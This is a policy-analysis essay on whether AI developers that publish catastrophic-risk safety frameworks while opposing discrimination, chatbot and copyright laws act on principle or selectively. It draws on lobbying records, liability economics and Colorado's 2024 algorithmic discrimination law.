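# Whether opposing present-harm AI laws while adopting catastrophic-risk frameworks is principled or inconsistent

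## What AI developers adopted and what they opposed

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. All five have published a catastrophic-risk framework, a company policy for testing for and limiting dangers such as mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over an AI system. Several of them, or their trade associations, have also fought laws and lawsuits over harms already occurring: discrimination in decisions such as hiring, harm to chatbot users, and the unlicensed use of creative work to train models. The term "present-harm law" covers both new statutes on these harms and lawsuits brought under existing ones.

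Developers say they objected to bad drafting, conflicting state rules and unproven legal theories. Critics say the companies accept responsibility only where the burden is small. Much of the disagreement depends on how much a company commits to when it publishes a framework, and how that compares with what a present-harm law would require.

### What a framework contains

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. By the end of 2025, twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The twelve include the five companies above, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, and smaller developers such as Cohere and G42.

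Most frameworks follow the same sequence. The company names a danger and works out how a model could contribute to it. It then sets a capability threshold, a level of skill at which the model would make that danger materially worse. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Staff test how close the model comes to the threshold, and the company adds safeguards if the model reaches it. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. Others limit what users can get out of the model, for instance by blocking requests for help with a biological weapon. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks also set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions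 for halting development.

Nearly all of the frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and many also cover the automation of AI research. In METR's comparison, only Cohere and NVIDIA list discrimination, and no company lists copyright. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework with 24 categories of AI risk that MIT researchers drew from the literature. OpenAI prioritized testing in three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), which left 21 of the 24 categories, including unfair discrimination, without priority.

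That omission is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because both companies address other harms elsewhere. OpenAI tests its models for bias and fairness outside the framework, as Coggins and colleagues acknowledge, and Anthropic handles other harms through its usage policy and its research on social effects. OpenAI says its framework covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Discrimination is much older than AI, and courts can often order compensation for it, so a developer could leave it out on those criteria and still take it seriously. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI does not explain which criterion each excluded harm fails.

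### What a framework binds a company to

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management group SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. The researchers also graded only what companies wrote, and their actual practices may be better or worse.

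The frameworks' wording matters more for this question than their scores. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for large steps like pausing development. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk competitors' models already pose. Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's chief executive can reject the internal safety group's advice or decide without it, although the board can reverse the decision.

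Anthropic made the most visible retreat. On February 24, 2026, it withdrew its public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. In a post on the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible without help from governments. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or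 if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is containing the risk and its own protections fall short of theirs.

Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic gave up less than the headlines implied when it dropped its pledge to pause. A footnote in the earlier version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The pledge was therefore always conditional, though many people took it as firm and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic kept every safeguard already in place and promised public risk reports every three to six months. They still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times,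 to version 3.4, by the time METR compiled its list, *Published company policies*.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. But OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, as its framework requires. Under the framework's 2025 text, the chief executive decides what is sufficient, with the board as a check.

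The frameworks can still affect what companies do. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build the filters against chemical and biological misuse that it switched on in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. A framework can require engineering time and sometimes delay a product, but it does not by itself give an injured person any legal claim against the company.

### From voluntary policy to damages

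Voluntary policies and laws constrain AI companies in different ways. Under a *voluntary policy*, a company whose chatbot is popular with teenagers might promise to test for replies that encourage self-harm, but it could change that policy whenever it chose. Under a *disclosure duty*, it would have to publish its test results or report incidents to a state agency. Officials could penalize it for failing to report or for reporting falsely, but it would still choose its own safeguards. Under a *duty of care*, it would have to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, and a regulator or court would decide what was reasonable. Under *liability for damages*, it would have to pay the person it injured or that person's family.

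These overlap in practice. An ordinary negligence suit seeks damages for breach of a duty of care. A statute can also create a duty of care that only the state attorney general may enforce, so companies and their opponents often fight hardest over the private right of action, which lets injured people sue under the statute themselves. A safe harbor, by contrast, protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, such as following a recognised standard.

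California's 2025 catastrophic-risk law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to write and publish a framework and to comply with it. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though they add that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. Each company still decides most of what it promises in its framework, and a vague promise is harder to break. Anthropic meets its statutory duties through a separate compliance document, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. In the European Union, developers that sign the code of practice under the AI Act must give regulators a framework that meets set criteria, so they have less freedom to decide what it contains.

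### Three kinds of present-harm law

Discrimination rules cover automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Federal civil-rights law already forbids employers and lenders to discriminate, with or without software. Newer state laws, beginning with Colorado's broad 2024 statute, also impose duties on the companies that build the systems. A frontier developer usually sells a general model that someone else turns into a hiring tool, so part of the argument is about who in that chain should be responsible for a biased result.

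Rules for chatbots come from both legislatures and courts. State bills typically require operators to protect minors and to respond safely when a user mentions suicide. California's SB 1119, for example, would require age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and company. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI and Google face a growing number of wrongful-death suits in which relatives allege that a chatbot encouraged or affirmed a user's self-harm before a suicide. Plaintiffs in such cases rely on long-standing law about negligence and defective products.

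Copyright claims need no new statute either. Authors, artists and publishers argue that copying their work to train a model infringes their rights. Developers reply that training is fair use, the exception in American law that permits some unlicensed copying. A successful plaintiff who qualifies can recover damages for each work without proving financial loss, and training sets contain very many works.

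Catastrophic-risk laws and present-harm laws tend to impose different kinds of duty. SB 53 mainly requires a developer to publish a plan and keep to it, whereas chatbot and copyright plaintiffs seek money. A company that supports SB 53 but fights a family's lawsuit may be responding to the kind of harm or to the kind of duty, and those two positions alone cannot show which. Bills that break this pattern are more useful for telling the two explanations apart. SB 1047, a catastrophic-risk bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed a duty of reasonable care, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI endorsed SB 1119, a present-harm bill, in September 2026.

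### How a company's position becomes visible

The best evidence of a company's position is a statement in its own name, such as a letter to a legislator or governor, testimony at a hearing, or a position registered with the legislature. Even these statements need careful reading. On SB 1047, Google registered "Oppose Unless Amended", Anthropic "Support If Amended", and Meta only "Concerns", although Meta lobbied against the bill. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic told the governor that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, a much weaker statement than an endorsement.

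OpenAI's record on SB 53 is less clear. In 2025 the company wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom urging California to align with federal and international rules and warning against a patchwork of state requirements. Some critics read the letter as opposition. The Future of Life Institute's late-2025 scorecard listed OpenAI as having no public stance. A year later Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". The letter is stronger evidence of what the company wanted while the bill was pending, because Lehane was writing later, when OpenAI was changing its approach. Lehane acknowledges that the company now backs some bills it had earlier declined to endorse, and attributes this to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

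Much lobbying goes through trade associations, which makes it hard to attribute positions to individual companies. An association's members have differing interests, and its staff may take a position that one member pushed for, another disliked and a third never discussed. Scorecards can mislead readers about who opposed a bill. In 2025, Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), both linked to Google and Meta, opposed New York's RAISE Act, a catastrophic-risk bill. In the July 2025 edition of its scorecard, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Meta had opposed the act "through multiple affiliated groups", but for Google it wrote only that groups with ties to the company had done so. The AI Alliance, another group affiliated with Meta, also objected, but that hardly justifies treating the same CCIA letter as Meta's own act and not as Google's.

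A trade group's letter opposing a law is fair evidence that a member tolerated the opposition, because the member pays dues, can argue inside the association, and can disagree in public. The evidence is stronger if the member makes the same argument under its own name.

Campaign money can also be hard to attribute to a company. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and senior executive of OpenAI, helped found Leading the Future, a political committee that has raised more than $125 million and campaigns against what it calls burdensome regulation. Lehane says that OpenAI does not fund such committees directly, and Brockman's involvement is only indirect evidence of the company's position. Anthropic itself donated $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI guardrails.

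### Recorded positions

The most systematic public record is the Future of Life Institute's indicator of policy engagement, which collects each company's statements, testimony, consultation responses and trade-group links. The Institute takes a side in these debates, and one of the seven experts who grade the companies leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A larger limitation is that the indicator covers only AI safety regulation. Its American entries deal with catastrophic-risk bills and preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It has nothing on Colorado's discrimination law or copyright, so evidence about those has to come from the disputes themselves.

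Positions on preemption have also shifted. Anthropic opposed a federal override of state AI laws in 2025 but said later that year that it would prefer a federal standard to a patchwork of state rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would write California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then preempt state laws.

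The table lists company positions as the Future of Life Institute recorded them in its editions of July 2025, late 2025 and July 2026. Each heading gives the year of the bill or debate, and "trade group" means the Institute cited an association but no statement from the company itself.

| Company | SB 1047, California (2024) | SB 53, California (2025) | RAISE Act, New York (2025) | SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Federal preemption (2025) |
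|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Concerns, then cautious support | Endorsed | None recorded | Endorsed | Opposed; later preferred a federal standard |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance | None recorded | Endorsed | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade groups opposed | Trade group opposed | Supported |
| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Trade groups opposed | Trade group opposed | Supported |
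| xAI | Elon Musk, its chief executive, supported it | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance |

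## What each reading claims and what would tell them apart

Two explanations fit much of this record. On the merits reading, developers opposed present-harm laws because the laws had real defects, and they would accept well-made ones. On the selective-responsibility reading, developers accept duties that burden them little and resist those that expose them to enforcement or damages. Both explanations predict many of the same positions, so a list of bills supported and opposed cannot show which is right.

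### The merits reading

Developers complain most often about conflicting state rules. In the post accompanying its letter on SB 53, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of rules from some 1,000 pending state bills could slow innovation without improving safety.

That complaint seems to conflict with the company's later support for several state laws. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, offers a way to reconcile them through what he calls "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another's laws until they have built a national standard in practice. On this account, OpenAI objects to differences between state laws but not to states legislating. Lehane argues that differing rules are hard to enforce and use up engineering time that companies, especially small ones, could spend on safety. But he also wants states to keep experimenting outside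 frontier safety, and he names youth protection first. OpenAI would therefore have trouble using the patchwork argument against a state bill on children and chatbots.

The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes the fullest argument on the merits against holding developers liable for misuse, in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*. The firm cannot speak for developers, but its arguments would help them. It wants no "get-out-of-jail free" cards for people who use AI to break the law. It says fraud, civil-rights, consumer-protection and negligence law already apply, and that governments should pay for enough investigators to enforce them. The firm concedes that a developer is better placed than a user to change how a model behaves, but argues that a developer facing liability for every misuse would block whole categories of requests, leaving legitimate users with a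 worse tool. It also argues that large judgments would favor the companies rich enough to survive them.

a16z's specific proposals are less even-handed than the principle. The firm would presume that users are liable for outputs they prompted, suggests caps on damages and a cut-off date for claims, and prefers enforcement by officials to private lawsuits. Each proposal can be reasonably defended, and the firm accepts that children and mental health may need separate rules. Together, though, the proposals would leave many injured people with less recourse than they have under existing law.

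A developer that supports catastrophic-risk laws also cannot accept all of this argument. In an earlier argument for regulating the use of AI rather than its development, a16z objected that rules on building models do not directly protect consumers. That objection applies to SB 53 at least as well as to a discrimination law.

### The selective-responsibility reading

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, gave an early version of this reading after a Senate hearing on AI. She told The Verge that industry figures "position accountability right out into the future" by talking about hypothetical machines smarter than people. She expected that the licensing system several witnesses proposed would become a box-ticking exercise that left companies free of real liability. Her colleague Amba Kak said in an interview excerpted by the institute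 that "the thing that really scares these companies is regulation. Regulation today."

Critics can make this case without accusing anyone of lying, by comparing how much the various laws would burden companies. A company gives up little by supporting a law that requires what it already does. According to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026), the state laws OpenAI favors carry few penalties and little new liability for catastrophic harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that stricter state proposals have failed while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice have become law".

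Lehane's account supports the critics. He told Politico that he modeled the state campaign on the technology industry's success with state privacy laws, which privacy advocates regarded as giveaways, particularly because they prevented people from suing. He also said that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway, and that the open question was how. A company that expects regulation might endorse a mild law mainly to avoid a harsher one.

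Google has drawn related criticism. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to draft state chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products.

Two points complicate this reading. First, the companies differ. When Anthropic opposed an Illinois liability bill in 2026, it told Fortune (2026) that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Second, publishing a framework may expose a company to more liability than it appears to. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already affect American negligence cases, because courts ask what a reasonable company would have done. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat operator negligent for lacking a working radio receiver, although most operators lacked one too, because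 a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a plaintiff could use a developer's framework to show that the company foresaw a danger and knew of a safeguard.

The critics also do not object to catastrophic-risk law as such. Myers West told ABC News that she welcomed the preventive approach of one California bill, but pointed out that it did not address biased algorithms used to set workers' pay or determine access to health care.

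### Does talk of extinction divert attention?

Some critics go further and say developers talk about extinction to draw attention away from current harm. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares developers with the cigarette makers who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in 1953. Those executives responded to evidence that smoking was dangerous by calling for more research. In Kayser-Bril's account, AI executives achieve the same delay by pointing to a larger future danger.

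Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. An American government document of 2016 and a European Commission document of 2021 listed risks from AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that May, then praised voluntary rules. Some months later, Kayser-Bril says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. But fear of falling behind American and Chinese companies could also have led her to do this. Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed that the extinction story was working than planned it together.

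Civil-society groups had a similar worry about American policy. Data & Society (2024), the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and others wrote to the Commerce Secretary in March 2024 about the government's new AI Safety Institute, insisting that work on theoretical risks must begin with the ways AI is harming people now. This demand about priorities does not depend on any claim about what the companies intended.

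Policy and funding mostly do not show that warnings of extinction crowded out other concerns. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risk. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made large grants to groups working on current harms, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, and in November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work. Colorado passed its discrimination law in 2024.

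Some evidence supports the claim that attention to catastrophic risks reduced attention to current harms. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers and only one with issues such as rights and fairness. The funding figures also cover a short period, and nobody can observe how much attention current harms would have received without the warnings about catastrophe. Still, the claim's supporters need better evidence than they have offered.

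The selective-responsibility reading does not depend on warnings about extinction distracting anyone. A company could sincerely fear extinction and still fight every law that might cost it money.

### Consistent, sincere or justified

People who call the developers hypocritical often run together three questions, about consistency, sincerity and justification.

A company that supports SB 53 and opposes a chatbot bill is taking positions on different laws, so it contradicts itself only if it has stated a principle that covers both. If it says that it opposes all state regulation of AI, its support for SB 53 contradicts that. If it says that it opposes state laws that conflict with one another, it may support both bills, one or neither. A purely self-interested company can also be consistent, since it could follow the principle "support whatever costs us least" for years without contradicting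 itself. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a company keeps to the principle it gives in public.

Whether a company is sincere depends on its motives, which are hard to observe and usually mixed. Its lawyer may worry about damages while its safety researchers worry about bioweapons, and both may think a particular bill is badly written. A company can also sincerely support a policy that benefits it. a16z openly says that its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it profits from rules that keep the public's trust in AI. The firm has a financial reason to hold its view, but the view may still be sound.

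Whether a position is justified depends on the law. If a bill would force a small clinic to audit its appointment software, that is a defect no matter who points it out or why. Likewise, a sincere company can be wrong about what a bill would do.

### A principle that could reconcile the two positions

A developer that opposes present-harm laws while adopting catastrophic-risk frameworks needs a reason to treat ordinary and catastrophic harms differently if it wants to defend both positions. The best one comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared rules that apply before an accident with lawsuits after it as ways of making people careful. Which works better depends on whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims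 would actually sue, and what each system costs to run.

He put most of this into mathematics in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Let *x* be what a firm spends on precautions, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and *h* the harm an accident would do. Society does best if the firm chooses *x* to minimize the total cost of precautions and expected harm:

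*x + p(x)h*

A firm that faces only lawsuits minimizes something else:

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the probability that victims sue, *y* is the firm's assets, and *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the assets. A firm cannot pay more than it has, so it ignores any harm beyond its assets. It also discounts harm it may never be sued for. Each of these leads it to take too little care. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay in full "judgment proof", and Shavell (1986) notes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that firms as well as individuals can be in this position.

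Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and a new model with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. A $500 million precaution would remove the danger, and victims would certainly sue. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the precaution is worth twice its price to society. But the company can lose only its $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. If it cares only about money, it will skip the precaution, and a regulator has good reason to require it.

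Now suppose the same company sells a product with a 10% chance of causing a more ordinary harm, $1 billion in injuries, which a $50 million precaution would prevent. The expected harm is $100 million, and the company could pay all of it. The threat of lawsuits is enough to make it buy the precaution, even without regulation.

The company's size also matters. In the first example, liability alone would justify the precaution for a company with more than $500 billion to lose. Google's parent, Alphabet, has a stock-market value in the trillions, so the argument applies to Google only if the catastrophe is even larger or would destroy much of the company's value before victims could collect. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes the general point that being judgment proof matters for rich firms only in large catastrophes. Trout also cites studies of environmental damage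 that found strong evidence of the effect.

So there is a respectable reason to want advance rules for catastrophes and to leave many other harms to the courts. Lehane comes close to it when he argues that federal testing could prevent harms, so the country would rely less on holding companies accountable afterwards. But according to The Nation (2024), Anthropic wanted SB 1047 to rely on deterrence instead of enforcement before any harm occurred, which is nearly the opposite of Shavell's division.

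### What the principle would require of a developer

The argument for treating catastrophes differently assumes that lawsuits will deal with ordinary harms. A developer that relies on this argument must therefore accept liability for those harms. If it also seeks immunity from such lawsuits, it removes the reason for leaving ordinary harms to the courts.

A company can accept liability in principle and still argue that its product did not cause a particular death, or that it took reasonable care. It can also reject strict liability, under which it would pay even if it had been careful. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence, which is harder while standards of reasonable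 practice are still forming. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security.

Shavell's argument also requires some advance rules for ordinary harms. In the second example, if victims sued only 40% of the time, the company's expected bill would fall to $40 million, so it would no longer buy the $50 million precaution. Shavell gives two common reasons why victims do not sue: they cannot trace the harm to its source, or the harm is spread so thinly that no single case is worth bringing. Discrimination by software often fits both descriptions. A rejected job applicant may never learn that a program scored the application, or how it scored other people's. A death after months of recorded chatbot conversations is much easier to trace. The principle therefore supports leaving many chatbot injuries to the courts, but it gives a developer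 little basis for opposing a well-drafted discrimination law.

Laws such as SB 53 that let each company write its own framework raise a further difficulty. In Shavell's model, a regulator sets the standard because the firm would choose one that is too low. A firm that sets its own standard would take no more care than it would without the law. Publication and public pressure may lead firms to take more care, and developers know more than regulators about their own models. But the principle supports requirements that come from outside the company, which developers would find harder to accept.

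Shavell's analysis gives even less support to a safe harbor. He found that using rules and liability together is generally best, and observed that in most areas of law a firm that meets the regulations can still be sued. In one of his numerical examples, regulation alone would require each party to spend $86.12 on care. When the parties have enough assets and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best requirement drops to $70, because the threat of liability makes most of them spend more anyway. When assets and the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, liability adds nothing to regulation. Even then, keeping liability does no harm in the model, which leaves out the cost of running the courts.

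The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer make a better argument for a safe harbor. They assume that courts and regulators both make mistakes about whether a firm should have taken a precaution. Firms that fear a mistaken verdict may give up activities that benefit other people. Replacing lawsuits with regulation can then be efficient, provided the benefits to society exceed the harm from firms that take too little care. A developer could use this argument honestly, but it would have to show that the regulation is competent, and a framework the company wrote for itself would hardly count as competent regulation.

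Some advocates reject the division. In its case for a model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) wants strict liability for catastrophic harm as well. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few companies control the evidence, and that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller businesses. Shavell's model offers a partial objection, since strict liability cannot make a company pay money it does not have. Compulsory insurance might help, as Trout suggests, because a careless company would pay higher premiums long before any disaster.

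### Which evidence counts

An observation helps to choose between the readings only if it is more probable under one than another. The ratio of those probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much it helps.

Suppose a company opposes a bill with a serious drafting flaw. It would do so perhaps 90% of the time if the merits reading is right, and perhaps 95% of the time if the selective-responsibility reading is right, since the flaw gives it a convenient argument. Someone who began by thinking the readings equally likely should now give the merits reading a probability of about 49%, so the opposition is almost no help in telling the two apart.

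If lawmakers repair the flaw and leave the penalties in place, the company might support the repaired bill 70% of the time on the merits reading but only 20% on the other reading. If it does support the bill, the likelihood ratio is 3.5 to 1, and the probability of the merits reading rises from 50% to about 78%. If it refuses, which has a probability of 30% on the merits reading and 80% on the other, the probability of the merits reading falls to about 27%. These figures are illustrative and people will disagree about them, but the second observation matters far more than the first for any plausible choice of figures.

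Nathan Calvin of Encode, who has clashed with OpenAI over its lobbying, told Politico he would have predicted that OpenAI would try to keep mandatory audits out of the Illinois bill. Instead, OpenAI endorsed the bill with the audits in it. Calvin has not dropped his other criticisms, but he saw signs of "a deliberate reset". The endorsement is evidence against the selective-responsibility reading because Calvin leaned toward that reading and did not expect it.

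Six tests look for evidence of this sort in the disputes.

| Test | Question | Merits reading expects | Selective-responsibility reading expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent-objector test | Did people with no stake in the companies raise the same objection? | Yes | Sometimes, when a real flaw is convenient |
| Cure test | Did opposition end once lawmakers removed the stated defect? | Yes | No; a new objection appears |
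| Like-case test | Did the company apply the same objection to bills it favored? | Yes | No |
| Alternative test | Did the company propose or accept another enforceable duty covering the same harm? | Yes | No, or only a voluntary promise |
| Courtroom test | Do the company's arguments in court match what it tells legislators about existing law? | Yes | No; existing law is enough in the legislature and does not apply in court |
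| Cost test | Does the company's position follow its own legal and commercial exposure more closely than its stated principle? | No | Yes |

The independent-objector test is better evidence of whether an objection is justified than of why a company made it, because an opportunistic company would also pick the objection that neutral experts find convincing.

The cure test, which checks whether a company drops its opposition once lawmakers fix the flaw it objected to, is probably the most informative, but only if the amended law still imposes a real duty. Lawmakers often fix a definition and delete the private right of action in the same amendment. If the company then drops its opposition, the result fits both readings, because either change could be the reason.

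The like-case test applies only when the two bills share the disputed feature. A company that calls "reasonable care" too vague in a chatbot bill should say the same about a catastrophic-risk bill with that wording, but it need not say so about a bill that only requires disclosure. The alternative test requires an enforceable proposal, so a usage policy or a new parental control does not meet it. A company with a small policy staff may fail this test and still be sincere, because it may not have the capacity to draft a proposal.

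The courtroom test needs some care, because defense lawyers raise every argument they can. A company that tells legislators negligence law is enough can still deny that it was negligent in a given case without failing the test. It fails if it tells the judge that negligence law cannot apply to its product.

The cost test can distinguish principle from self-interest only when the two would lead a company to take different positions on a bill. If a company opposes a bill that would be expensive for it, either motive could explain the opposition, even if the company cites principle. Supporting an expensive bill, or opposing a cheap one that would also burden its rivals, is some evidence of principle. A chatbot law costs more for a company with many teenage users than for one that sells mainly to businesses, so endorsing it can be weaker evidence of principle for the second company.

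Supporters of each reading can also explain away any result. A defender of the companies can always find another flaw in a bill. Critics can treat every law that a company accepts as too weak to count, and *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) already argues that weak regulation is no better than none. Critics may be right about particular laws, but they need to say what a strong law would contain before the company takes a position on it. A single decision by a company can also pass or fail several tests at once, so three passes on the same bill are weaker evidence than one pass on each of three unrelated bills.

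## Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Colorado passed the broadest state law on discrimination by AI systems. State leaders spent two years trying to fix it, and legislators replaced it before it took effect. Its critics included the governor and the attorney general, who had no AI products to sell, so the dispute is a useful test of the merits reading. The replacement is harder to interpret because legislators removed several duties along with the flaws.

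### What SB 24-205 required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) dealt with "consequential decisions", which largely determine whether a person gets a job, a loan, housing, insurance, health care, schooling, legal help or an essential government service, and on what terms. An AI system was "high-risk" if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in one. Algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavored people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. The definition included impact, so a system could discriminate without anyone intending it.

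The law divided responsibility between developers, who build or substantially modify a system, and deployers, who use it on people. A company that sold employers a program for ranking job applicants, for example, was a developer. It had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination arising from the program's intended and contracted uses. It had to give employers documents describing the training data and how the company had tested for discrimination and tried to reduce it. It also had to publish a summary of how it managed these risks. If the company learned that the program had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

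The employer, as the deployer, also owed reasonable care. It had to run a risk-management program and complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification. The assessment was a written analysis of the system's purpose, data, performance and risk of discrimination. The employer had to tell applicants about the system before making a decision, and give rejected applicants the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Employers with fewer than 50 staff could skip much of this paperwork if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

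Enforcement was milder than these duties suggest. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so individuals could not sue under it. A company that followed the statute's specific requirements and the attorney general's rules was presumed to have used reasonable care. A company that found and fixed its own violation had a defense if it also followed a recognized risk-management standard.

The law had drafting problems. Its exemption for spreadsheets, calculators and question-answering chatbots did almost nothing, because it covered them only when they neither made a consequential decision nor were a substantial factor in one, and such systems were not high-risk anyway. Any AI output that assisted a decision and could alter its outcome counted as a substantial factor, so a frontier developer could reasonably wonder whether its general-purpose model became high-risk whenever a recruiter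 pasted a résumé into it. The law partly addressed this concern by limiting the developer's duty of care to intended and contracted uses.

### Critics with no product to protect

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, "with reservations". In a letter to legislators quoted in Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*, he criticized its "complex compliance regime" and called for federal rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws. He had told reporters he was comfortable with the bill because it would not take effect until February 2026, leaving time to improve it.

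Four weeks later Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the law, proposed changes in an open letter (State of Colorado, 2024). They wanted to narrow the definition of AI to the riskiest systems and regulate the developers of those systems instead of smaller companies that use AI inside ordinary purchased software. They also wanted to replace advance disclosure with investigations by the attorney general after the fact, and the consumer's right of appeal with a right to complain to the attorney general.

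The letter shows that the complaint about breadth was more than an industry pretext, so it passes the independent-objector test. But the three officials were not wholly independent. They wrote that "home grown businesses" had warned them about prohibitive costs, and Polis, a former technology entrepreneur, wanted Colorado to attract technology companies. Rodriguez is the most persuasive of the three because he was criticizing his own law. Weiser would have had to enforce it, and HR Dive (2026) reports that he called it "problematic". Several mayors also objected to the cost of implementing the law, according to Complete Colorado (2026), a news site published by a free-market think tank. Cities use software to make decisions about residents, so the mayors had their own compliance costs to consider.

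None of the changes in the 2024 letter required Colorado to drop the developer's duty to prevent discrimination. The officials wanted the law to focus on developers and preferred enforcement after the fact, and the attorney general could have enforced a duty of care that way. Their criticism therefore supports narrowing the law and easing the burden on small deployers much more than it supports relieving developers of the duty.

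Trade groups raised some of the same objections. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, told Polis that the bill's definition of AI could describe all software, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). It also argued that consumers would be unable to tell whether discrimination had caused a decision, so they could appeal any decision they disliked. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis to veto the bill, arguing that nobody had comprehensively analyzed where existing law fell short. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that some technology companies and the Consumer Technology Association also urged him to reject it.

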